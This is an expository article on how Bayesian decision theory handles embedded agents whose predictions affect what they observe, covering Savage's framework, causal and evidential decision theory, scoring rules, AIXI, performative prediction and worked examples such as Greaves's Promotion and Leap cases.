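# Embedded agents whose predictions affect what they observe in Bayesian decision theory

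## How Bayesian decision theory separates predictions from observations

Bayesian decision theory describes how an agent should form beliefs and make choices when it is uncertain about the world. The agent holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them when evidence arrives, and picks the act with the best expected result. In the standard form of the theory, the agent uses its observations to update its predictions, but its predictions do not affect what it observes.

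An agent's predictions often have no effect on what it observes. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, for example, doesn't affect the Moon. But a central bank's published inflation forecast can affect inflation, and a patient's confidence can affect how well they recover. The bank and the patient are embedded agents, physical parts of the world they predict. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of Bayesian decision theory still holds in such cases. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing where the theory separates predictions from observations, which it does in several places.

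### Learning from evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. Probabilism requires credences to behave like probabilities: across a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold, they are never negative and they add up to 1. Conditionalization governs change. An agent that learns E, and learns nothing else, drops its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. For any hypothesis H this comes to

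new c(H) = c(H | E) = c(H and E) / c(E)

where c(H | E) means the credence in H given E, and c(E) must not be zero. The common factor matters. If two possibilities are both compatible with the evidence, the evidence alone cannot tell them apart, so someone who began twice as confident in one as in the other stays twice as confident.

Bayes' theorem rearranges the formula into a more convenient shape:

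c(H | E) = c(E | H) × c(H) / c(E)

Here c(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence came in; c(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true; and c(H | E) is the posterior.

Suppose a forecaster in an unfamiliar town considers two hypotheses about its climate. If the town is wet, the chance of rain on any given day is 0.8. If it is dry, the chance is 0.2. She has no reason to favour either, so she gives each a prior of 0.5, and her forecast of rain for the first day is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. She now has probabilities for four possibilities: wet town and rain (0.4), wet town and no rain (0.1), dry town and rain (0.1), and dry town and no rain (0.4). Then it rains. She sets the two possibilities without rain to zero and divides the remaining 0.4 and 0.1 by their sum, 0.5, which gives a posterior of 0.8 for the wet hypothesis and 0.2 for the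 dry one. Her forecast for the next day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second rainy day would raise her probability for the wet hypothesis to about 0.94 and her forecast to about 0.76. If the first day had been dry instead, her probability for the wet hypothesis would have fallen to 0.2 and her forecast to 0.32.

That calculation used both probabilities and an event. The forecaster supplied the probabilities, her forecasts of 0.5 and 0.68, whereas the rain was an event in the world that she observed. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, but an event either happens or doesn't, and once the forecaster has seen it, her credence in it rises to 1. The E in the formula stands for an event, so 0.68 can't replace it. The standard theory keeps this distinction, though some Bayesians find it too sharp and would let a single item, such as a market price, serve as both forecast and evidence.

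The likelihoods in the example, 0.8 and 0.2, describe the town under each hypothesis and do not depend on the forecaster. She would have used the same two numbers if she had announced 0.9 on the first morning or kept quiet. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls an agent who is entitled to reason this way a pure observer. The fact that such an agent holds a belief must neither help cause the belief to be true nor be evidence that it is true.

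The evidential condition can fail even when the causal one holds. A patient whose optimism speeds recovery violates the causal condition. But suppose an infection makes people gloomy and, by a separate route, makes them relapse. A gloomy patient's forecast of a relapse then does nothing to cause it, but still gives both the patient and a doctor who hears it reason to worry.

### Choosing between acts

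Bayesians usually tie credences to choices through bets. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with credence a in a proposition should be willing to pay up to $100 × a for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true. Someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation will then pay $75 for one ticket and $30 for the other, collect $100 whatever happens, and lose $5. Bayesians call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and use it to argue that credences ought to obey the probability rules. But linking credence to price relies on the separation between predictions and observations, because a price of $75 makes sense only if buying the ticket doesn't change the probability of the proposition.

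The classic framework for choices in general comes from Savage (1972), *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage defines the world as whatever the person choosing is concerned about. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten.

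| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted (7.5) | Five-egg omelet (8) |

The numbers in brackets are utilities, measures of how much the cook wants each consequence. They are not Savage's and serve only to show the arithmetic. The rule is to prefer the act with the highest expected utility,

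EU(A) = Σ c(S) × u(A, S)

where the sum runs over the states S, and u(A, S) is the utility of the consequence that act A has in state S. A cook who is 90% confident in the egg gets 9 for the bowl, 8.8 for the saucer and 7.55 for throwing it away, and should break it straight into the bowl. At 80% the figures are 8, 8.6 and 7.6, and the saucer wins.

The rule works here because the egg is already good or rotten. Breaking it into a saucer does not change which it is, so the same credence can go into every row. This is act-state independence, the condition that the probabilities of the states do not depend on what the agent does. Konek and Levinstein point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that Savage insisted on this condition for using the theory, although his formalism does not state it.

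Savage's rule can fail when a person's act affects which state occurs. For example, each evening a person can turn the oven on or leave it off, and the states are that they eat heartily or go hungry. Turning the oven on costs money for gas. Eating heartily is better without paying for gas, and so is going hungry. Leaving the oven off is therefore better in both states, so it has higher expected utility whatever the person's credences are, and under Savage's rule they should never cook.

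The chance of a good meal depends on whether the agent turns the oven on, so the agent needs a separate credence for each action. Suppose a good meal is worth 10, the gas costs 1, and the chance of a good meal is 0.95 with the oven on and 0.05 with it off. Turning the oven on then has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−1) = 8.5, while leaving it off has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The mistake is to use a single credence p for both actions. This gives 10p − 1 for turning the oven on and 10p for leaving it off, so leaving it off always scores higher by 1.

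One could answer that the person chose bad states. Savage makes a similar move when he considers a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. He replaces the two states with four, one for each combination of egg and culinary fact. Likewise, the states for the oven should be something like "the oven works" and "the oven is broken", which the act does not affect. This answer is enough for ovens, but it becomes more complicated when the act is a prediction and the outcome depends on it. A state would then have to specify what would happen after each prediction the agent might make (a response function, in the later literature), so "it rains tomorrow" would no longer be a state.

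The other solution is to keep the states and change the formula. Konek and Levinstein present it through the work of the philosopher James Joyce, who held that Savage's rule is wrong to assess acts using the agent's present credences. He thought it should use the credences that are appropriate on the supposition that the agent performs the act. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree on this but disagree about what kind of supposition to use.

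Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcomes to expect given that one performs it, and so uses ordinary conditional credences:

V(A) = Σ c(S | A) × u(A, S)

Causal decision theory judges an act by the outcomes it would bring about:

V(A) = Σ c(S ‖ A) × u(A, S)

The double bar marks a subjunctive supposition, what would be the case if the agent were to do A. One way to compute it, due to David Lewis, is to move the credence from worlds where the agent does not do A to worlds where the agent does, in proportion to how similar those worlds are to the actual one. A familiar example about the Kennedy assassination shows the difference between the two bars. *If Oswald did not kill Kennedy*, someone else almost certainly did, but *if Oswald had not killed Kennedy*, probably nobody would have.

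Both theories tell the hungry person to turn on the oven. They disagree in cases like another of Konek and Levinstein's, in which a man with no memory wakes on a rooftop holding a rifle. A despot is about to speak in the square below, and three government snipers are already taking aim at him. The man is either a patsy whom the government has left there to take the blame or a forgetful lone vigilante, in which case the security service has probably discovered his plan and taken extra precautions. Only the vigilante is likely to have the nerve to shoot. Shooting would therefore be bad news, because it would be evidence of extra security and hence of the despot's survival. But the man's shot would raise the chance of a hit in either case, from roughly 48% to 49% with extra security and from 99.9% to 99.98% without it.

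Suppose also that the man's credence in extra security is 90% if he shoots and 10% if he does not. His conditional credence in the despot's death is then about 0.54 given that he shoots and about 0.95 given that he holds fire. If the death is all he wants, under evidential decision theory he should hold fire. Under causal decision theory he should shoot, because the shot makes the death more likely whether or not there is extra security. Evidential decision theory responds to evidential dependence and causal decision theory to causal dependence, the same two kinds that appear in Greaves's conditions. The evidential formula reduces to Savage's when an act is no evidence about the states, and the causal formula does so when the act has no causal influence on them.

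### Scoring a forecast

Announcing a forecast is itself an act, so the same condition appears in the theory of how to reward forecasters. The usual measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between an agent's credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. A single forecast x scores (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not, and lower scores are better. The forecaster who said 0.68 scores about 0.10 if it rains and about 0.46 if it stays dry.

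A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can get it only by reporting her true credence. For the Brier score this takes one line to prove. Let her true credence be p. The score she expects from reporting x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

and since the last term does not contain x, she does best by making the squared term zero, with x = p. If p is 0.68, honesty has an expected score of 0.2176. Reporting 0.9 to sound decisive raises it to 0.266, and reporting a flat 1 raises it to 0.32.

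The proof is correct, but it holds p fixed as x varies. This again assumes act-state independence, with the report as the act and the weather as the state. If the chance of rain depended on the forecast, p would change with x and the last term would no longer be constant. Accuracy-first epistemology treats accuracy as the fundamental good for beliefs and derives the Bayesian norms from it. Konek and Levinstein observe that early work in this programme also considered only cases where the probabilities of states do not depend on the credences one adopts.

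### The boundary around the agent

In his book, Savage treats the agent as separate from the world almost without comment. He suggests "states of the person" as another name for consequences, to distinguish them from states of the world. One of his examples of a world is the entire past, present and future history of the universe, which would presumably include the person and their upcoming decision. His most serious objection to using so large a world is that it is vague, and he does not discuss the decision-maker's place inside it.

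A formal model of a learning agent must define the agent's inputs and outputs. One example is AIXI, an idealised agent that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proposes as a mathematical definition of optimal intelligence. In each cycle, the agent produces an action, which may depend on the whole history so far. The environment then returns a percept, which may depend on that history and the new action. The percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent aims to maximise its total reward over its lifetime.

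Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share only two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape for its calculations, which the other cannot read. The agent's predictions about what it will see next are part of its private calculations, so the environment has access to them only through the actions they lead to. This separation is part of Hutter's model, whereas Savage had to add it as a warning.

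How such an agent learns is easiest to see in the notation of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, who call agents of this type "decoupled". The agent has a collection of possible environments ν and gives each a weight w(ν). Its prediction for the next percept e, after history h and action a, is the weighted average

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

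and once e has arrived, it multiplies each environment's weight by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a). This is the rain forecaster over again. The wet town and the dry town are the two environments, 0.5 is the starting weight of each, and one rainy day multiplies the weight of the wet town by 0.8 / 0.5 to give 0.8. The only addition is the action a, and a appears solely to the right of the bar. The agent predicts percepts given its actions. It assigns no probability to the actions themselves, and choosing one does not, until a percept comes back, change its mind about which environment it is in.

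AIXI applies this scheme to all computable environments, with more weight on those that a shorter program can generate. To choose an action it looks ahead over every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon, averaging over percepts and taking the best option at each of its own moves. No computer could carry this out, since AIXI is uncomputable. That has an odd consequence for the boundary. AIXI considers only computable environments, so none of the worlds it considers could contain AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter: it believes that it acts on the environment from outside, with a policy that no event in the environment can overwrite. (Hutter's 2003 paper does speak of an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, but the word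 there means only that the agent has an environment to deal with.)

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts real agents with AIXI. It illustrates AIXI's situation with a character named Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the channels between them are fixed and he knows what they are. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Because he is not in the game, he can use his own mind without having to model it.

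AIXI makes three separate assumptions: its input and output channels are known, it is big enough to model its entire environment, and it doesn't need a model of itself. Ordinary Bayesian practice makes milder versions of these assumptions. The rain forecaster knows that she observes the rain and that her forecasts affect nothing. Her two hypotheses cover every kind of town she thinks possible, in all the detail she cares about, and neither includes her.

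Emmy, the other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which agents like her differ from Alexei. They lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. These differences are related. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent has room for a second copy of the agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's output ends. The copy can also work out the agent's expectations by running the same calculation, without reading the agent's private work tape, and then act on them.

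A small example from MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* illustrates the problem for prediction. A mapmaker wants to accurately map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The crew will see her map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. Even perfect knowledge of the terrain and the crew's intentions would not help her, because the route depends on which map she draws.

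## What goes wrong when a prediction changes the outcome

Predictions can affect their outcomes in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another. The mapmaker fails because the road crew sees her map and builds around it, so hiding the map would solve her problem. But if a patient's pessimism slows their recovery, hiding the forecast would not help, because the pessimism is harmful whether or not anyone else hears about it.

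### How a prediction reaches its outcome

The most familiar way for a prediction to change its outcome is by being published. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. The change can make the forecast wrong or make it come true. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, its readers may withdraw their money and cause one. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani called forecasts of this kind public and contrasted them with private forecasts, which have no effect on events.

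A forecast can change the outcome even when it is kept private, if the forecaster acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which founded the study of this problem in machine learning, describes a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher rate makes default more likely, even if the applicant never learns of the estimate. Sometimes people make a forecast in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who estimate a patient's risk of a condition so that they can prevent it. If they succeed, the forecast of illness turns out wrong.

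Standard theory can often handle cases where a prediction influences the outcome through the agent's acts. Like AIXI, the bank can make a separate prediction for each act, estimating the risk of default at each interest rate. None of these conditional estimates affects the applicant until the bank chooses a rate.

This method fails when the belief itself changes the outcome, because there is no separate act to condition on. A climber's doubt may make her hands shake, an interviewer may read a candidate's confidence from his face, and a second copy of an agent can work out what the first one expects. In these cases, even a private prediction can affect the outcome.

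A belief may also be evidence about its own truth without having any effect, as with the gloomy patient's forecast of a relapse.

### Response functions and fixed points

For all these routes, let x be the agent's prediction for some event, and let the response function f(x) be the probability of the event when the prediction is x. For the rain forecaster in a wet town, f(x) is 0.8 whatever x is. A fixed point is a prediction with f(x) = x, which is still correct after it has had its effect. A constant response function has exactly one fixed point, so the forecaster can talk about "the" chance of rain without mentioning her forecast.

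An agent that knows its response function f and its own credence can consistently hold that credence only if it is a fixed point of f. Suppose its credence is 0.7 and it knows that f(0.7) = 0.4. It then has grounds for a credence of 0.4 in the same event, and it can't keep both.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, put numbers on the bank run. In their example the probability of a run, after a newspaper's AI publishes the forecast x, is

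f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those are the fixed points. A forecast of 0.5 makes the probability 0.476. If the newspaper corrects its forecast to 0.476, the probability falls again, and repeated corrections lower it towards 0.1. A forecast of 0.7 makes the probability 0.718, and repeated corrections raise it towards 0.9. The newspaper settles on 0.6 only if it forecasts exactly 0.6. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be accurate, but the bank's customers would much prefer 0.1.

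### Cases with one fixed point, many or none

In Promotion, one of several small cases Greaves devised to isolate the difficulty, Alice's insecure boss favours people who lack confidence, and he can tell how confident she is because she is bad at pretending. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. At a credence of 0.9, her chance is 0.1. If she notices this and lowers her credence to 0.1, her chance rises to 0.9, and correcting herself again returns her credence to 0.9. The only fixed point is 1/2. Alice can find it by solving x = 1 − x, but she will never reach it by adopting each new chance as her credence.

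In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore a fixed point. Bob has a practical reason to be certain of success, because he would then get across. But his evidence doesn't favour certainty over a credence of 0.3, which would be just as accurate.

In Arrogance, Dave wonders whether he is arrogant. He believes that arrogant people seldom suspect it, so he treats a low credence in his own arrogance as evidence that he is arrogant. His credence that he is arrogant, given that he ends up with credence x, is 1 − x. This is the same response function as in Promotion, with the same fixed point at 1/2, but here it describes evidence instead of an effect. Suppose a pill could raise a person's credence to 0.9. Taking it would hurt Alice's chance of promotion, but it would not change Dave's character.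 Once Dave knew that the pill had caused his high credence, that credence would not be evidence about his character either. An evidential decision theorist can treat Alice and Dave alike, whereas a causal decision theorist has to treat them differently.

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, changes Promotion so that it has no fixed point. Alice now gets the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2, so f(x) is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If her credence is 0.3, she will get the promotion and should be certain of it. But if she becomes certain, she won't get it. She also won't get it if her credence is exactly 1/2. Campbell-Moore pairs this with an example adapted from Carr, in which a yoga student can do a handstand exactly if her credence that she can is at least 1/2. That response function has two fixed points, 0 and 1.

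Alice has no fixed point because her chance jumps suddenly at 1/2, whereas a continuous response function always has one. A more realistic boss might misjudge her credence slightly, so that her chance falls steadily from 1 at a credence of 0.45 to 0 at a credence of 0.55. She would then have a fixed point at 1/2, but it would be of little use to her. If her credence slipped by 0.01 to 0.51, her chance would fall to 0.4, and she would be wrong by 0.11.

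Philosophers disagree about what Alice should do in the threshold case. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that one's judgment is unreliable from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. According to Campbell-Moore, they would say that a rational Alice should never accept that she is an anti-expert about her promotion, so she should not believe what she has apparently learned about her boss. This restores consistency, but Alice must then reject a claim about another person, however strong the evidence for it.

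Campbell-Moore also argues that the same move fails for a sentence about its own probability. Let π be the sentence "The probability of π is not greater than or equal to 1/2". In a formal language with enough arithmetic, the link between π and its probability is a theorem, so an agent can't avoid it by doubting the evidence. Campbell-Moore's earlier paper, *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), develops a semantics in which some such sentences get only a range of probabilities. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that an agent should suspend judgment about them. Both give up the assumption that a rational agent has a precise credence in every proposition.

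The threshold case also causes trouble for calibration, the requirement that about 70% of the propositions to which someone gives credence 0.7 should be true. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, gives the example of an agent, Annie, and a sentence that is true exactly when her credence in it is below 1/2. If Annie gives credence 0.3 to this sentence and others like it, they are all true, but if she gives them 0.7, they are all false. Bas van Fraassen's account of rationality requires that a person's credences could be calibrated over some larger set of similar propositions, and Annie fails this test whatever credence she has in the sentence.

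### An agent that learns from outcomes it influences

Alice and Bob know their response functions. An agent that doesn't know its own has to learn it from outcomes, but a standard Bayesian learner may treat these as evidence about a fixed chance. Suppose an agent, like the rain forecaster, thinks the chance of some repeated event is either 0.8 or 0.2. It starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, but the chance each time actually depends on its prediction.

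The odds on "chance 0.8" against "chance 0.2" are multiplied by four each time the event happens, because 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and divided by four each time it doesn't. The agent's beliefs therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of times the event has happened minus the number of times it hasn't. The table compares the true chance in repeated versions of Promotion and Leap.

| Lead | Credence in "chance 0.8" | Prediction x | True chance in Promotion (1 − x) | True chance in Leap (x) |
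|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

#### Repeated Promotion

The first prediction is 0.5, which happens to be right. If the event occurs, the agent's prediction rises to 0.68 but the true chance drops to 0.32, so the event will probably not occur next time, and the prediction will return to 0.5. If the event occurs again instead, the prediction rises to 0.76 and the true chance drops to 0.24. The more confident the agent becomes in "chance 0.8", the more likely the next outcome is to count against it, and the same is true of "chance 0.2". The prediction returns to 0.5 infinitely often and moves away again each time.

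In the long run, the agent is at least 94% confident in one of the two hypotheses about 26% of the time, although both are false. When it predicts 0.68, the event happens only 32% of the time. Comparing only averages would miss this error, because the agent's average prediction is 0.5 and the event happens half the time.

False hypotheses alone do not usually keep the agent from settling. Suppose the true chance were 0.6 and the agent's predictions had no effect on it. The lead would tend to grow, and the agent would wrongly become certain of 0.8, the nearer of its two hypotheses. A fixed chance would keep it from settling only if that chance were exactly 0.5. In repeated Promotion, the response to the agent's predictions keeps it from settling.

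Adding the hypothesis that the chance is one minus the agent's prediction solves the problem in this case. If the agent gives this hypothesis some credence, it gains credence relative to the other two over time, and the predictions approach 0.5.

Economists have studied the same kind of feedback when it runs through a learner's actions. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) consider an agent whose family of models doesn't include the true one. The agent acts on its beliefs, its action affects what it observes, and it updates on the result. For instance, a seller may have the wrong model of demand and learn about demand only at the prices it chooses to charge. Nyarko (1991) gave an early example in which the agent's action never converges. Esponda and colleagues show that the proportion of time spent on each action can converge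 even when the action doesn't, though sometimes the proportions don't converge either.

Whether an agent's beliefs converge can also depend on how much it cares about the future. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (2018) characterises the long-run behaviour of a Bayesian agent that has just two hypotheses and gives probability 0 to the truth. In a simple example with three actions, a short-sighted agent's beliefs converge, but a sufficiently patient agent's do not.

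#### Repeated Leap

In repeated Leap, the true chance of success always equals the agent's prediction, so each success makes another more likely. The agent starts by predicting 0.5, then predicts 0.68 after one success and 0.76 after two. Early failures push it just as strongly towards 0.2. With probability 1, it eventually becomes certain of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the frequency of successes converges to the same number.

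Two successes have probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability: a success followed by a failure has probability 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, and so does a failure followed by a success. A sequence is exchangeable if this holds at every length.

Suppose instead that someone tosses a fair coin to choose a chance of 0.8 or 0.2, and then keeps that chance for every jump. Two successes have probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, and a success followed by a failure has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This process gives every finite sequence the same probability as Leap does, because the agent makes the predictions a Bayesian would make about the coin-toss process, and each jump in Leap succeeds with the probability the agent predicts. An observer of the coin-toss process would eventually learn which chance the coin had chosen. The agent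 in Leap must therefore appear to learn this too, although no coin chose a chance in Leap.

The general result behind this argument is Bruno de Finetti's theorem that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one produced by picking a distribution at random and then sampling from it independently (Fortini and Petrone, *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, 2024). *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) gives the companion result, which goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949. If a Bayesian's own prior and model generate the data, the Bayesian's predictions and the observed frequencies converge to the same limit.

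Fortini and Petrone warn that the usual shorthand for de Finetti's theorem can misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists. They discuss someone who draws balls from an urn without knowing its mix of colours. She can calculate as if a random process had chosen the mix, although it was already fixed. Repeated Leap has no such fixed quantity. The first jump has a 0.5 chance of success, and if it succeeds, the agent has an 80% chance of ending up certain that its chance of success is 0.8. The result of the first jump therefore largely determines what the agent will conclude.

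Pólya's urn, a standard model of reinforcement, is a version of repeated Leap with many more hypotheses. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. The chance of red is always the current proportion of red balls, which is also what a Bayesian would predict after starting with every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* uses exchangeability to prove that the proportion converges to a random limit, but calls the exchangeability of the draws a stroke of luck. A small change to Leap would remove exchangeability. If the chance of the event were 0.1 + 0.8x, where x is the agent's prediction, the agent would still become certain of 0.8 or 0.2, but an agent certain of 0.8 would see the event only 74% of the time.

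When f(x) = x exactly, comparing the agent's predictions with how often the event happens can't expose the mistake. When the agent predicts 0.68, the event happens 68% of the time. Its belief that the chance is 0.8 also becomes true of future jumps. The agent is wrong to think that the chance was always 0.8 and would stay there if its own credence changed. Someone would have to change that credence and see what happened to the jumps to discover the error.

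Adding the truth to the agent's hypotheses doesn't help either. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the chance equals its own prediction. An outcome changes the credence in a hypothesis only if the hypothesis and the agent assigned that outcome different probabilities. The true hypothesis always assigns the same probability as the agent, so its credence stays at 0.1 forever, while the agent becomes ever more confident in whichever of 0.8 and 0.2 it is drifting towards.

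The machine-learning literature calls a similar idea performative stability. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that those data cannot show that it is suboptimal, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers. A different predictor might do better if someone used it, but the data from the first one generally don't reveal this.

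Results in economics about Berk–Nash equilibria suggest that such traps are common. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent's acts are best given its beliefs, and no other belief it considers possible fits the data from those acts better. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) study agents that have the wrong model and believe their acts don't affect the distribution of outcomes. They prove that such an agent can end up in any equilibrium that meets a certain strictness condition, whatever it believed at the start. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) shows that a false belief can persist even in an agent whose model allows for the truth. In the paper's model, output depends on a person's effort, their ability and an unknown state of the world, and the person can remain wrong about their ability if their initial beliefs are concentrated near a false equilibrium.

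These cases fail in separate ways, and fixing one failure can leave the others. Alice's threshold case has no stable prediction, though it would have one if her boss's judgment were slightly blurred. Ordinary Promotion already has a stable prediction, but the two-hypothesis agent's learning never settles there. In Leap the learning does settle, but there are too many stable predictions, and the agent itself produces the evidence that confirms the one it reaches.

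## The case for keeping agent and environment separate

A defender of the standard theory can accept that forecasts change outcomes. Announcing a forecast is an act, and the theory already covers acts that change the world. On this view, a newspaper whose forecast might start a bank run can treat publishing as a choice and consider what each possible forecast would cause, without needing a new theory of belief.

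### Announcing a forecast as an act

The repair begins by redefining the states, because "Alice gets the promotion" can't be a state if its probability depends on what she announces. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published in 1978) start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. The answers are counterfactuals of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". These can serve as states because Alice's announcement can change whether she gets the promotion, but not which counterfactuals were already true when she made it.

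A state can therefore be a complete list of such answers. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) defines a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every available action, so two actions and two consequences give four states. Lewis's dependency hypothesis, from *Causal decision theory*, is a similar notion. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes his definition of it as "a maximally specific proposition" about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its present actions.

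To apply this to Promotion, suppose Alice's boss can't read her face and goes only by the probability of promotion she announces. He has secretly drawn a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and he will promote her if her announcement is below it. If she announces x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x, as in the original case. She is choosing between announcing 0.1 and 0.9.

| State | Credence | If she announces 0.1 | If she announces 0.9 |
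|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold below 0.1 | 0.1 | No promotion | No promotion |
| Threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.8 | Promotion | No promotion |
| Threshold above 0.9 | 0.1 | Promotion | Promotion |

The fourth possible state, in which only the higher announcement would get her the promotion, has credence 0. Since the boss has already drawn the threshold, Alice can use the same credences in both columns, and act-state independence holds again. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives Gibbard and Harper's formula for the value of an act as

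U(A) = Σ prob(A □→ S) × D(S)

where S is now an outcome, A □→ S means "if I were to do A, S would obtain", and D(S) is how desirable S is. If the promotion is worth 1 and nothing else matters to Alice, announcing 0.1 is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and announcing 0.9 is worth 0.1.

Alice's private credence has no effect on the boss. Once she has decided to announce 0.1, she can justifiably be 90% confident of the promotion. If someone paid her for an accurate announcement instead, only the utilities would change. Her expected Brier score for announcing x would be (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at x = 0.5.

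These states do cause trouble for Savage's method of measuring credences. Savage infers a person's credences from her preferences among acts, which requires her to have preferences among all functions from states to consequences. Schipper points out that some of these functions make no sense once a state specifies where each action leads. One gives Alice the promotion in every state, even the one where neither announcement would get it for her. In Schipper's own example, with two actions and two consequences, only 4 of the 16 functions are coherent. He considers restricting the states, restricting the acts and allowing incoherent acts, and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines credences by choices, but it doesn't affect Alice's calculation if she already has her credences.

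AIXI extends the same approach to an agent that has to learn how the world responds. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) contrasts AIXI with Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction, which applies only when the agent can't influence the environment, as with weather forecasts. AIXI considers environments that may respond to its actions in any computable way, including relatively simple ones like Alice's boss.

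Hutter also proves that if the true environment is computable, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions have a finite sum over its lifetime. The bound on this sum depends on the length of the shortest program for that environment. The actions appear in the proof only as given conditions, and he calls them "pure spectators". However, the guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes, so AIXI may stay wrong about what would have followed the others.

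An agent that can choose its announcements freely can often correct such errors by experiment. Suppose Alice applies for promotion every year and has two hypotheses: either her chance is always 0.5, or it is one minus the probability she announces. If she always announces 0.5, she will never find out which is true. But if she announces 0.1 and gets the promotion, the odds on the second hypothesis rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If she doesn't get it, they fall by a factor of 5. The agent in repeated Leap couldn't vary its credence as an experiment.

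### How an agent can deceive itself with its own acts

There is also a positive argument for separation. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that an agent deludes itself if it treats its own outputs as evidence about the world. In their main example, an agent learns from experts who know which of two boxes contains a prize and which contains a frog. The experts always choose correctly, but the argument also works if they sometimes make mistakes.

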